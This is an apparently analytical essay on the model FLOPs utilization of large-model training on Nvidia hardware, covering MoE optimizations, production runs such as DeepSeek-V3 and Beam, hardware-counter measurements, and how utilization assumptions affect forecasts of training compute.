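Most of the improvements for MoE models reduced the time tensor cores spend waiting. The CPU was a major cause of these delays. CUDA Graphs can reduce the CPU's work by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, but only if every operation has a fixed size. In a model that keeps every token, the router determines how many tokens each expert receives, so the CPU had to wait for the GPU to send those counts before launching the experts' multiplications.

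Nvidia at first recorded only the parts of each layer whose sizes do not vary, such as attention and the router. Yan and colleagues found that this made DeepSeek-V3 train 10% faster on the GB200 but used about 7 gigabytes more memory. Nvidia's documentation for the software, *Mixture of Experts*, lists support for such partial recordings as new in January 2026.

For MLPerf 6.0, in June 2026, Nvidia recorded the entire training step. Its new kernels read the token counts directly from GPU memory, so the CPU no longer needs them. Memory was the harder problem because a recorded buffer has a fixed size, and one large enough for the worst case, when far more tokens than usual arrive at one GPU, would be mostly empty in normal use. Nvidia therefore made all layers share a single worst-case buffer. After each layer, a kernel copies the tokens that actually arrived into a compact store, where they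 stay until the backward pass.

The token exchange between experts was the other large source of waiting, taking 30–40% of each DeepSeek-V3 step on H100s even with a specialized library. Yan and colleagues paired the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that one could compute while the other exchanged tokens. They also split the backward pass in two, because the exchange doesn't need to wait for the gradients of the experts' weights. The part of the exchange that held up computation fell to under 5% of the step.

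If nothing else changed, a drop from 35% to 5% would make training 1.46 times as fast. The real gain was smaller because the library occupied 20 of the H100's 132 SMs during the overlap and reduced GEMM efficiency by roughly 20%.

Developers can also reduce the work they repeat. In an MoE model, recomputing the whole forward pass repeats the token exchange as well as the arithmetic. Yan and colleagues recompute only steps that take little compute but produce a lot of data, such as normalizations and activation functions. For DeepSeek-V3, this adds less than 5% overhead and frees 42 of the 131 gigabytes that intermediate results would otherwise take. Applying the router's weight before an expert's second matrix instead of afterward frees another 26 gigabytes, because the answer is the same but the software no longer has to save the expert's output.

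Freeing memory can raise speed indirectly. For Qwen3-235B, moving some intermediate results to CPU memory made it possible to stop splitting matrices between two GPUs, and throughput rose from 800 to 920 TFLOP/s.

Nvidia's notes on MLPerf 6.0 give separate gains for most of the changes it made to DeepSeek-V3 in that round:

| Change | Gain for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Recording the entire step, with more fused kernels | over 8% |
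| Hiding nearly all of the token exchange | 8% |
| Fusing the router's steps and speeding up token sorting | 5% |
| Balancing the pipeline stages, with an 8-bit output layer | 4% |
| 8-bit attention | not reported separately |

The four reported gains compound to 27%, which matches the GB300's improvement over the preceding three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s. The match is partly coincidence, because Nvidia reports the first gain only as a minimum, 8-bit attention must have contributed something, and the benchmark entry and the throughput test were different runs.

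The gains also vary widely between models. GPT-OSS 20B, a small MoE model, trained 93% faster after the entire step was recorded and kernels were fused. Its kernels are short, so launching them probably took a much larger share of the time. Two of the changes in the table, 8-bit attention and the 8-bit output layer, moved more arithmetic into FP8. So a run labeled MXFP8 can gain speed by using the format for more of the model, which is not quite the same as using the hardware better in a fixed format.

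### New chips every year

Software takes time to mature, and Nvidia now releases chips quickly. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, and they judged that it was progressing slightly more slowly than earlier generations had. Salvator reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets the Bar in New MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that its successor, the GB300, set records in MLPerf Inference version 5.1 less than half a year after Nvidia presented it. Rubin first appeared in version 6.1, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

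A simple example shows what this does to a fleet. Suppose a developer owns equal numbers of two chips, and the newer one has 2.5 times the peak of the older. Each chip runs at 22% of peak in its first year and at 33% after that, the same two levels as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. The fleet's MFU is its total delivered throughput divided by its total peak:

$$\frac{1 \times 33\% + 2.5 \times 22\%}{1 + 2.5} \approx 25\%$$

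A year later the developer replaces the older chips with a third generation, whose peak is again 2.5 times as high.

| Year | Older half of the fleet | Newer half | Fleet MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip A at 33% | Chip B at 22% | 25% |
| 2 | Chip B at 33% | Chip C at 22% | 25% |
| 2, if chip C is a year late | Chip A at 33% | Chip B at 33% | 33% |

Yearly replacement lowers the fleet's MFU once and then holds it steady below its mature level of 33%. MFU would keep falling only if kernels took longer to mature with each generation, or if new chips made up a growing share of the fleet's peak.

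Keeping old chips for longer barely changes the result. According to Digital Citizen, developers will probably use Blackwell systems for years after Rubin arrives. But if the developer in the example also kept chip A in the second year, fleet MFU would rise only from 25% to 26%, because chip A would supply about a tenth of the fleet's peak throughput.

The penalty depends much more on the kind of model. With the GB300's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from 50% to 53%, the fleet would run at 51%, close to its mature level. The example also overstates the penalty for chips that can reuse their predecessor's kernels. The GB300 started ahead of the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 because it reused most of the GB200's software, and Rubin should benefit from Blackwell's kernels in the same way. The full penalty is more likely when the architecture changes more deeply, as it did between Hopper and Blackwell,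 which required a redesign of FlashAttention.

Developers can avoid some of the loss by choosing which chip to train on. In its first year, chip B delivers 2.5 × 22% / 33% = 1.67 times as much training throughput as a mature chip A. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100 to own and operate. At that ratio, chip B would offer hardly any more training per dollar until its software improved. A developer might also keep the most important runs on familiar hardware. In mid-2025, the chips used for completed frontier-scale runs were still the H100, the H200 and Google's TPUs.

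Faster kernel development would shrink the penalty. If chip B reached 33% after six months instead of a year, its first-year average would be 27.5% and fleet MFU would be 29%. AI systems that write kernels could plausibly speed up development, but the training results so far are weak evidence that they have. Throughput rose somewhat faster on the GB300 (51% in seven months) than on the H100 (57% in eleven months), but the models and starting points were different, and Nvidia credits the GB300 record to its engineers without estimating what AI tools contributed.

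The evidence for automated search is better. The program Twill found good attention schedules in seconds, once a person had supplied the operations. For inference on the GB200, Digital Citizen reports that Nvidia simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million GPU-hours for testing. The resulting 38 improvements helped quadruple tokens per megawatt in a few months, and Nvidia says that over 90% of the improvements apply to other models.

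Even very fast kernel writing would remove only part of the lag. About half of the 27% gain in the MLPerf 6.0 table came from rows that are mainly new or fused kernels, and the rest came from scheduling communication and balancing the pipeline. AI tools might help with those tasks too, but the results are harder to test without a large cluster. Some delays come from unreliable hardware instead. Operators of the GB200 NVL72 told Patel and Nishball that the copper connections between its GPUs kept failing even after long testing, and that the tools for diagnosing the faults were poor.

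## Reports from production training runs

Engineers on short benchmark runs can tune every setting and force the router to share tokens evenly, whereas a production run lasts for weeks, has to produce a good model and stops whenever hardware fails. Between 2022 and 2024, developers reported reaching 38–55% of peak with dense models trained in BF16. The figures they have published since then range from 17% to 30%. Changes in the models and number formats explain more of this drop than changes in the chips do.

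### Published figures since 2020

Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. The paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had run at 21% of peak in 2020 and put PaLM at 46%. ByteDance later reported 55% on A100s with its training system MegaScale. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* (Lowman, Costello et al., 2025), from the cloud company Lambda, puts the usual range for large production runs at 35–45%. It cites PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B, which ran at 38–43%. Both are dense models, so the range is a poor guide to MoE training.

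Some newer reports cover other kinds of model. *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives throughput for Nvidia models that generate images and video. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Nano for Indian languages. The developer Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026.

| Date | Run | Model type | Chips | Format | Delivered (TFLOP/s per chip) | Peak used (TFLOP/s) | MFU |
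|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Dense | V100 | FP16 | 27 | 125 | 21% |
| 2022 | PaLM | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 275 | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | Dense | 12,288 A100 | BF16 | 172 | 312 | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | up to 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 380–430 | 990 | 38–43% |
| Dec. 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | MoE | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | 343 | 1,980 | 17% |
| Apr. 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | MoE | about 32,000 H100 | FP8 | 390 | 1,980 | 20% |
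| June 2026 | Cosmos 3 Nano | Dense, image and video | 1,024 GB200 | BF16 | 520 | 2,250 | 23% |
| June 2026 | Cosmos 3 Super | Dense, image and video | 2,048 GB200 | BF16 | 673 | 2,250 | 30% |
| Oct. 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano, further training | MoE | 128 H200 | BF16 | 254–261 | 990 | 26% |
| Nov. 2026 | Beam, steady state | MoE | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 473 | 2,250 | 21% |
| Nov. 2026 | Beam, with warm-up after restarts | MoE | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 405 | 2,250 | 18% |

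Where a developer reported only MFU, the delivered throughput is that MFU multiplied by the peak. The format and peak for Cosmos 3 are inferred from its throughput divided by its MFU, which is about 2,250 TFLOP/s, the B200's BF16 peak. Reflection uses the same figure, which it describes as the peak of the Max-Q version of the B300. If the peak were instead the 2,500 TFLOP/s that Nvidia's figures imply for the GB200 and GB300, MFU would be 21% and 27% for Cosmos 3 and 19% for Beam.

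The rows also cover different periods. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is an average over all of pre-training, the Cosmos 3 figures are for steady running, and the Nemotron 3 Nano figure comes from 50 steps of a launch test with half as many GPUs as the full run.

### FP8 runs on Hopper

DeepSeek did not publish an MFU for DeepSeek-V3, but its technical report contains enough to calculate one. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. The useful work is about

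$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.29 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Dividing by the GPU time in seconds gives the delivered throughput:

$$\frac{3.29 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600} \approx 343\ \text{TFLOP/s}$$

The H800 has the same tensor-core peak as the H100, so this is 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, which makes 17% the better measure of how fully it used the tensor cores.

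The shortcut's figure of 222 billion operations per token leaves out attention. Nvidia's benchmarks count about 250 billion for this model. By that count, DeepSeek delivered about 387 TFLOP/s, or 20% of the FP8 peak. Nvidia's later benchmark of the same model on 1,024 H100s reached 368 TFLOP/s, with tokens forced to spread evenly across the experts and faster links between the GPUs. A production run can therefore match a vendor's benchmark if its developers design the model and the software around the hardware.

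Meta reported 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, an MoE model trained in FP8. If the GPUs were H100s, that is 39% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak. A year earlier, Meta had trained the dense Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 at almost the same throughput. The speedup from FP8 apparently just offset the throughput lost to the MoE design. MFU measured against the BF16 peak stayed at about 40%, while MFU measured against the peak of the training format fell by half on the same generation of chip.

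### Beam on Blackwell Ultra

Reflection trained Beam, an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, mostly in BF16. The steady-state MFU of 21% corresponds to about 473 TFLOP/s per GPU. In Nvidia's BF16 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, the same chip delivered 961 TFLOP/s.

Several design choices probably contributed to the gap. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters per token, so the GPUs do little arithmetic for each token they route and exchange. DeepSeek-V3 does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Reflection also kept Beam's residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, in 32-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of steps that read and write this stream, and these steps move twice as many bytes as they would in BF16.

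Reflection found other losses in the software. One normalization kernel occupied so many SMs that the kernels exchanging data between GPUs had to wait, and replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. Python's automatic garbage collection also paused processes at different times, and each pause held up all the other processes. Reflection turned this off and instead collected garbage in all processes at once, every 50 steps.

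Reflection's run avoided two common causes of low MFU. Reflection recomputed none of the forward pass during pre-training, and it kept each group of experts within one rack, so the token exchange stayed on NVLink. The run also used BF16, so it didn't need the scale factors and conversions that slow FP8 training. Reflection doesn't report how much each remaining cause contributed to the shortfall, so the share that better software could recover is unknown.

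Tuning can make a large difference on a new chip. Lowman's group trained Llama 3.1 70B on 16 B200s with a default configuration designed for the A100 and got an MFU of 24%. After they stopped splitting each matrix across eight GPUs, reduced recomputation and made other changes, MFU reached 50%. Beam's engineers had already done much of this tuning, but a team that carries over old settings could lose half of its throughput and wrongly attribute the loss to the chip.

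### The cost of restarts

Beam's run recovered from a failure 103 times, or about once every five hours. Half of the recoveries took less than 10 minutes to reach the first new step. But MFU then climbed back slowly, typically taking 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the run crashed again before MFU had finished climbing. The slow climb is why average MFU was 18% instead of 21%.

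MFU excludes time when training is stopped, and it counts steps as useful work even if a rollback later discards them. Reflection accounts for both losses with goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that remain in the final model. Goodput was 77% for the whole run. It rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection relaunched the run with better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new schedule for saving checkpoints.

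The published totals allow a check. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, which leaves 20.2 days for training:

$$\frac{6 \times 23.4 \times 10^{9} \times 23.8 \times 10^{12}}{6{,}144 \times 20.2 \times 86{,}400} \approx 312\ \text{TFLOP/s}$$

This is about 14% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s peak, which matches an MFU of 18% multiplied by a goodput of 77%. If every step processed the same number of tokens, the GPUs averaged about 300 TFLOP/s before the relaunch and 370 after it. Greater reliability therefore made training almost a quarter faster with the same chip, format and model.

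DeepSeek averaged 343 TFLOP/s on the older H800, more than Reflection achieved on the GB300, and the number format helps explain the difference. DeepSeek trained in FP8, and the H800's FP8 peak of 1,980 TFLOP/s is not far below the GB300's BF16 peak. By training in BF16, Reflection gave up most of the newer chip's advantage in peak throughput but avoided the risks of training in a less precise format.

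### Production runs in FP4

Nvidia has trained at least two large MoE models in FP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one that used an NVFP4 recipe for all of pre-training. When Nvidia tried switching that model to MXFP8 near the end, the loss improved but accuracy on later tests did not. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia does not give an MFU, a training throughput or the GPU-hours needed to calculate them.

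Following its FP4 recipe, Nvidia kept several parts of Ultra in higher precision: the last 16 of its 108 layers, the attention projections, the output projections of the Mamba layers, the projections into and out of the experts' smaller working space, and the layers that predict additional tokens. When Nvidia continued training from three checkpoints in BF16 instead, the loss differed from that of the FP4 run by less than 0.4% on average.

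An attempt to raise throughput also wasted work during Ultra's training. To speed up communication, Nvidia accumulated the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens, and Nvidia had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume 32-bit accumulation. The discarded steps would lower goodput but not MFU.

The best evidence on speed comes from a run that Pedersen and colleagues monitored for 711 hours on 6,144 GB200s. They describe the model only as an MoE hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, which fits both Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. The run normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant when its operators switched to BF16 alone for debugging. The debugging periods were not a controlled test, but the finding is plausible because Nvidia's benchmark of Super gained only 3% from NVFP4 over MXFP8.

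On large multiplications alone, the same researchers found NVFP4 about 3.4 times as fast as BF16 on a GB200, so the tensor cores were not the obstacle. In the full run, the layers left in wider formats, the conversions and the waiting must have cancelled nearly all of that gain.

Lowman's group point out that MFU has no commonly accepted definition for a run that mixes formats. Pedersen's group solve this by weighting the peaks. If a fraction *sᵢ* of the operations runs in a format with peak *Pᵢ*, the effective peak is

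$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i / P_i}$$

For a GB200 that does half of its operations in BF16 and half in NVFP4, the weighted peak is 4,000 TFLOP/s. A run that delivers 800 TFLOP/s would have an MFU of 20% against this peak, compared with 32% against the BF16 peak and 8% against the FP4 peak. The weighted MFU is useful for judging kernels, but it hides the throughput lost by leaving layers in BF16, because doing so lowers the denominator.

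### What hardware counters measure

Developers choose which runs to publish, and they can miscount operations. Pedersen's group avoid both problems by reading two counters built into every recent Nvidia GPU. One gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active, and the other gives the clock speed. Their estimate of utilization is

$$\text{share of cycles active} \times \frac{\text{actual clock}}{\text{clock assumed in the published peak}}$$

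The counter-based method needs no information about the model or the number format, but it counts repeated work and padding, so it is closer to hardware FLOPs utilization than to MFU. In one run on 256 GB200s, the software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counters showed 34% utilization. Recomputing the forward pass accounted for nearly all of the difference.

The researchers applied the method to 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. Both the counters and the software's own reports gave an average utilization of 25% of the BF16 peak. An internal review of Nvidia's clusters had found an average MFU of about 20%, well below the 35–50% the company considers healthy. These were mostly research jobs, some on only eight GPUs, and few teams tune an experiment as carefully as a flagship run.

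Some losses had simple causes, such as a debugging option left on in a job on 256 H100s, which made the GPUs check every exchange of data over a slow connection. Turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. Other jobs reported higher utilization than they achieved. The software for an MoE model with 16 billion parameters reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. Its calculation used expert vectors four times as wide as the real ones, and the corrected MFU was 18%. An unusually high published MFU for a new MoE design therefore deserves some suspicion.

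*Measure GPU Compute Efficiency at Scale with NVIDIA Tensor Flop Utilization* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a larger survey, covering 54.8 million GPU-hours. General language-model training averaged 17.2%, and the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. The average is lower than the 2025 sample's 25%, but the two samples may contain different models, chips and formats, so the difference alone does not establish a decline. Counters of this kind measure each operation against its own format's peak, so a shift from BF16 to FP8 would lower the average even if every job ran faster.

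The counters also cover a long 16-bit GEMM on both Hopper and Blackwell, which the evidence on single multiplications lacked. On an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the clock speed used to calculate the published peak. If the tensor cores were active in 95% of cycles, utilization was about 70%. On a GB200, measured utilization was about 55%. This suggests that the utilization ceiling for large BF16 multiplications fell by roughly a fifth between the generations. The estimate relies on one test per chip and an assumed activity rate for the H100, but a decline is consistent with the chips' power limits.

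### Separating the chip from the model

Llama 3.1 405B trained at 41% of peak on 16,384 H100s, and Beam trained at 19% of the GB300's peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. Both used BF16, so the number format does not explain why Beam's MFU was less than half of Llama's. Benchmarks of Qwen3-235B give a rough idea of the cause, because it is also an MoE model and has a similar number of active parameters to Beam, about 22 billion.

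| Change | Evidence (BF16 MFU) | Effect on MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model to MoE model on H100s | Llama 3.1 405B at 54%, Qwen3-235B at 32% | × 0.60 |
| H100 to GB300 | Qwen3-235B from 32% to 36% | × 1.12 |
| Larger gap between benchmark and production | Llama from 54% to 41%, Beam from 36% to 19% | × 0.69 |

The three effects multiply to 0.46, the ratio of 19% to 41%. The switch to an MoE model has the largest effect, and the newer chip, with its larger NVLink domain, slightly raised utilization. The last row is the least certain because it combines everything that separates Beam from a tuned benchmark, including the 32-bit residual stream. Some of that difference could be due to the chip if Blackwell is harder to program outside Nvidia. Llama's own gap may also reflect the older software Meta used.

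Uneven routing is one reason to expect a larger gap for MoE models. The benchmarks in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* exclude it. In Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, the busiest expert in a typical layer received about 1.2 times the average number of tokens. In the first MoE layer, that ratio grew from about 5 to about 12 during training.

An MoE model with a lower MFU may still be a good choice, because it may learn more from each operation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four MoE designs trained on 64 GPUs. One design reached a lower loss than a second for the same number of operations, but the second had about 1.2 times the MFU and, later in training, a lower loss for the same GPU time. Developers who choose a design only by how much it learns per operation may therefore get lower utilization and take longer to reach the same quality.

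### Longer contexts, larger clusters and reinforcement learning

Training on longer texts lowered Beam's MFU further. Reflection reports 13.7% for a later training stage with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for one with 512,000. Part of that decline occurs because Reflection's MFU leaves out attention, which takes a growing share of the work as documents get longer. Llama 3.1 405B's MFU, which includes attention, fell only from 41% to 38% when Meta lengthened the sequences from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. Beam's two long-context stages took less than four days together, so they change its average MFU for the whole of training very little.

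The effect of cluster size is less clear. Llama 3.1 405B's MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 H100s to 16,384. Among the 608 monitored jobs, those on 1,024 GPUs averaged an MFU of 35% and those on 5,888 averaged 14%, but jobs on 1,536 averaged only 12%. These groups trained different models, which probably affected MFU more than the number of GPUs did. Cosmos 3 had a higher MFU on 2,048 GPUs than on 1,024 because the larger cluster trained a larger model. Bigger clusters fail more often, which reduces goodput even when MFU holds steady.

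Reinforcement learning may change the average more than either. The model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so most of the work is generating text, which makes poor use of the tensor cores. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, more than twice the GPU time of pre-training. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs ran the model for every one that trained it. Reflection gives no MFU for this stage. If developers keep moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the overall utilization of their fleets could fall even as each kind of work becomes more efficient.

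### Epoch AI's trend

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 per year across 22 models, with a 90% interval of 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2. Epoch left utilization out of its account of what drives training compute because the sample and the effect were both small.

The estimate is evidence against a steady decline in the years it covers, but it provides little evidence about Blackwell. A sample of this kind can include only models whose utilization is known, and developers have more reason to publish a good figure than a bad one. Gains were also easier in the early years, because GPT-3's 21% left much more room for improvement than PaLM's 46%. Growth of 10% a year would take a run's utilization from 40% to 60% in a little over four years, and 60% is already about the most that large matrix multiplications alone can sustain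 on a B200.

The recent trend in utilization could depend on which peak throughput is used as the denominator. Measured against the BF16 peak, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 ran at 35% and 39% utilization, close to Llama 3.1. Measured against the FP8 peak, they ran at 17% and 20%. A data set will therefore show a sharp fall at the switch to FP8 if it uses the peak for each run's own format, but stable utilization if it always uses the BF16 peak.

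### What closed labs disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the MFU of their current models, so data on the largest training runs is mostly unavailable. Their figures may be much higher than Beam's, because these labs have the most to gain from tuning. But they also train on larger clusters and probably use complicated MoE designs, which would lower MFU.

Vendors' customer stories do not show whether utilization rose or fell. NVIDIA reports that Cohere trained three times as fast on the GB200 and that Thinking Machines Lab's training and serving speeds doubled on the GB300. Each has about 2.5 times the peak throughput of an H100 in the same format. If both customers had moved from H100s without changing formats, MFU would have risen by a fifth for Cohere and fallen by a fifth for Thinking Machines, but NVIDIA does not say whether they did.

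One leaked figure is much lower than any in the table. By May 2026, The Information had reported that xAI was reaching an MFU of about 11%, citing someone who had seen an internal memo. The company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The report does not make clear which peak throughput xAI used, or whether the figure includes idle chips and work other than pre-training. If the figure covers the whole fleet, it is more comparable to Nvidia's 17.2% average than to the MFU of a single well-tuned run.

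## Consequences for forecasts of training compute

A forecaster who knows how many chips a developer will have still needs to know how much of their peak throughput a training run will use. The most serious mistake is to combine the peak throughput of a low-precision format with an MFU typical of BF16 runs, which can inflate a compute estimate by a factor of two or more. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a twofold error shifts a forecast date by about five months. A gradual decline in utilization would shift it less over the next few years.

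### From chips to training operations

The number of operations in a training run is

$$\text{training operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak throughput} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{time}$$

with time in seconds. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organization fills in its database of AI models, applies the formula to ImageGPT. The developer disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and an MFU of 30%, the estimate is

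$$2{,}500 \times 125 \times 10^{12} \times 0.3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

When a developer publishes the model's size and training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because this doesn't require guessing the utilization. A forecast of a future run usually has to start from the hardware instead.

Time in the formula means time spent on steps that end up in the final model. A forecaster who uses calendar time must also multiply by goodput. Reflection's Beam, for example, trained for 20.2 days on 6,144 GB300s. Assuming an MFU of 40% throughout gives about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that the model needed. Beam's lower steady-state MFU accounts for a factor of 1.9, and restarts account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

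Forecasts of AI capabilities often use effective compute instead of raw operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If new methods halve the compute needed, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 2 × 10²⁶. Utilization determines how many operations the chips perform in a given time, so halving MFU reduces effective compute as much as losing half the chips.

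Several influential forecasts multiply software efficiency by training compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), these include Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, which model how automating AI research would speed up progress.

"Software" improvements include both faster kernels, which raise MFU, and better training methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress by the GPU-hours it saves and also assumes a rising MFU counts faster kernels twice.

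Some design choices raise algorithmic efficiency but lower the number of operations per second achieved in training, or the reverse. Suppose an MoE model needs half as many operations as a dense model to reach the same capability, but runs at an MFU of 32% (the figure for Qwen3-235B on H100s) instead of 54% (Llama 3.1 405B on H100s). The same chips then provide 19% more effective compute rather than twice as much. FP4 involves a similar trade-off when it speeds up training but leaves the model with a slightly higher loss.

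### What forecasters assume

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the training runs in AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It counts operations in FP16, which has the same peak as BF16 on these chips. A headline chart uses an MFU of 40%, the figure people often quote. A table of compute budgets uses 30%, and a footnote gives 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training.

The projected runs imply utilization of 20–33%. In the table below, the number of chips is the leading company's share of global compute multiplied by the share of its compute that it uses for training.

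| Projected run | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Duration | Operations | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 240,000 | 8 months | 1 × 10²⁷ | 20% |
| Agent-1 | 650,000 | 8 months | 4 × 10²⁷ | 29% |
| Agent-2 | 1.9 million | 12 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 33% |

Dean rounds the operations to one digit, so the implied values are rough. They are still closer to the values reported for recent production runs than 40% is.

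The forecast's conversion to FP8 is less cautious. Dean expects frontier runs in early 2027 to use 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or "4e28 FLOP at fp8 precision". That doubling requires FP8 to train twice as fast as BF16. When Patel and Nishball tested GPT-3 on H100s with mature software, FP8 was about 1.5 times as fast, which would give 3 × 10²⁸. With DeepSeek-V3's 13% gain from FP8 on the GB300, the figure would be under 2.3 × 10²⁸.

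Epoch AI considers an MFU of 30–50% typical for large distributed runs. Its guide uses the peak throughput of the run's number format and counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. When a developer doesn't report utilization, the guide estimates it from comparable models of the same period. This works for an FP8 run only if the comparison models also used FP8, or if someone adjusts their MFU.

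Epoch AI has also broken down the past growth of training compute into the other factors in the formula. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold per year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Their product is 3.6-fold, below the direct estimate of 4.17-fold, because different models lack data for different factors. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.27-fold per year. Utilization would have accounted for about 7% of growth if the breakdown had included it.

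MFU equals training operations divided by the product of the other three factors in the formula. Growth of 4.17 in training operations and 4.27 in that product would therefore imply nearly flat utilization. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates cover different sets of models and some of the figures for training operations were calculated from an assumed MFU. Those figures would not show a fall in real utilization.

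Estimates of overall growth have since risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, later revised to about 75%. They also expected growth in training compute to slow.

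*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) still predicted that coding would be automated at a certain level of effective compute. It added two ways to estimate that level, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue. Utilization still affects when a developer reaches that level.

The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies more on observed progress. It forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters' largest single source was a report by the evaluator METR, from which they infer that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. An extrapolation from observed progress is less sensitive to an assumed MFU, because that progress already reflects the utilization the company achieved. A change in utilization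 would affect the extrapolation only if it departed from the recent trend.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Forecasters often convert different chips to H100 equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's theoretical peak 8-bit throughput by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. Dean uses total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100's total processing performance is about 15,800 in both BF16 (990 × 16) and FP8 (1,980 × 8).

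The choice between BF16 and FP8 makes no difference on Hopper and Blackwell but a large difference on Rubin, whose FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. The last column below uses the throughput delivered in Nvidia's FP8 tests of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by BF16 peak | By FP8 peak | By measured FP8 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
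| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | – |

Measured by 8-bit peak, 100,000 Rubin GPUs equal about 880,000 H100s. If a forecaster multiplied that count by the H100's BF16 peak and a BF16 MFU of 40%, the result would be 2.2 times what the Rubin GPUs could do in BF16 at the same MFU. Before Nvidia published details, Dean expected Rubin to have six times an H100's FP16 peak, which is too high for BF16 and too low for FP8.

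For the GB300, the count on paper is too low, because its larger memory and higher power limit do not affect its FP8 peak.

### How large the errors are

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its operation count, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ excluding attention, can be calculated without assuming an MFU. Multiplying its 2.664 million GPU-hours by the H800's FP8 peak and an MFU of 40% gives 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is 2.3 times that count. Using the BF16 peak instead, with the same MFU, gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is 15% too high.

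The BF16 method did well here partly because it ignored both the speedup from FP8 and the lower utilization of MoE models, and these errors offset each other. For a dense model, ignoring the speedup can cause a larger error. In Nvidia's benchmark, an H100 delivered 822 TFLOP/s on Llama 3.1 405B in FP8. A forecaster who used the BF16 peak and the 54% MFU measured for that model in BF16 would expect 535 TFLOP/s, which is 35% too low.

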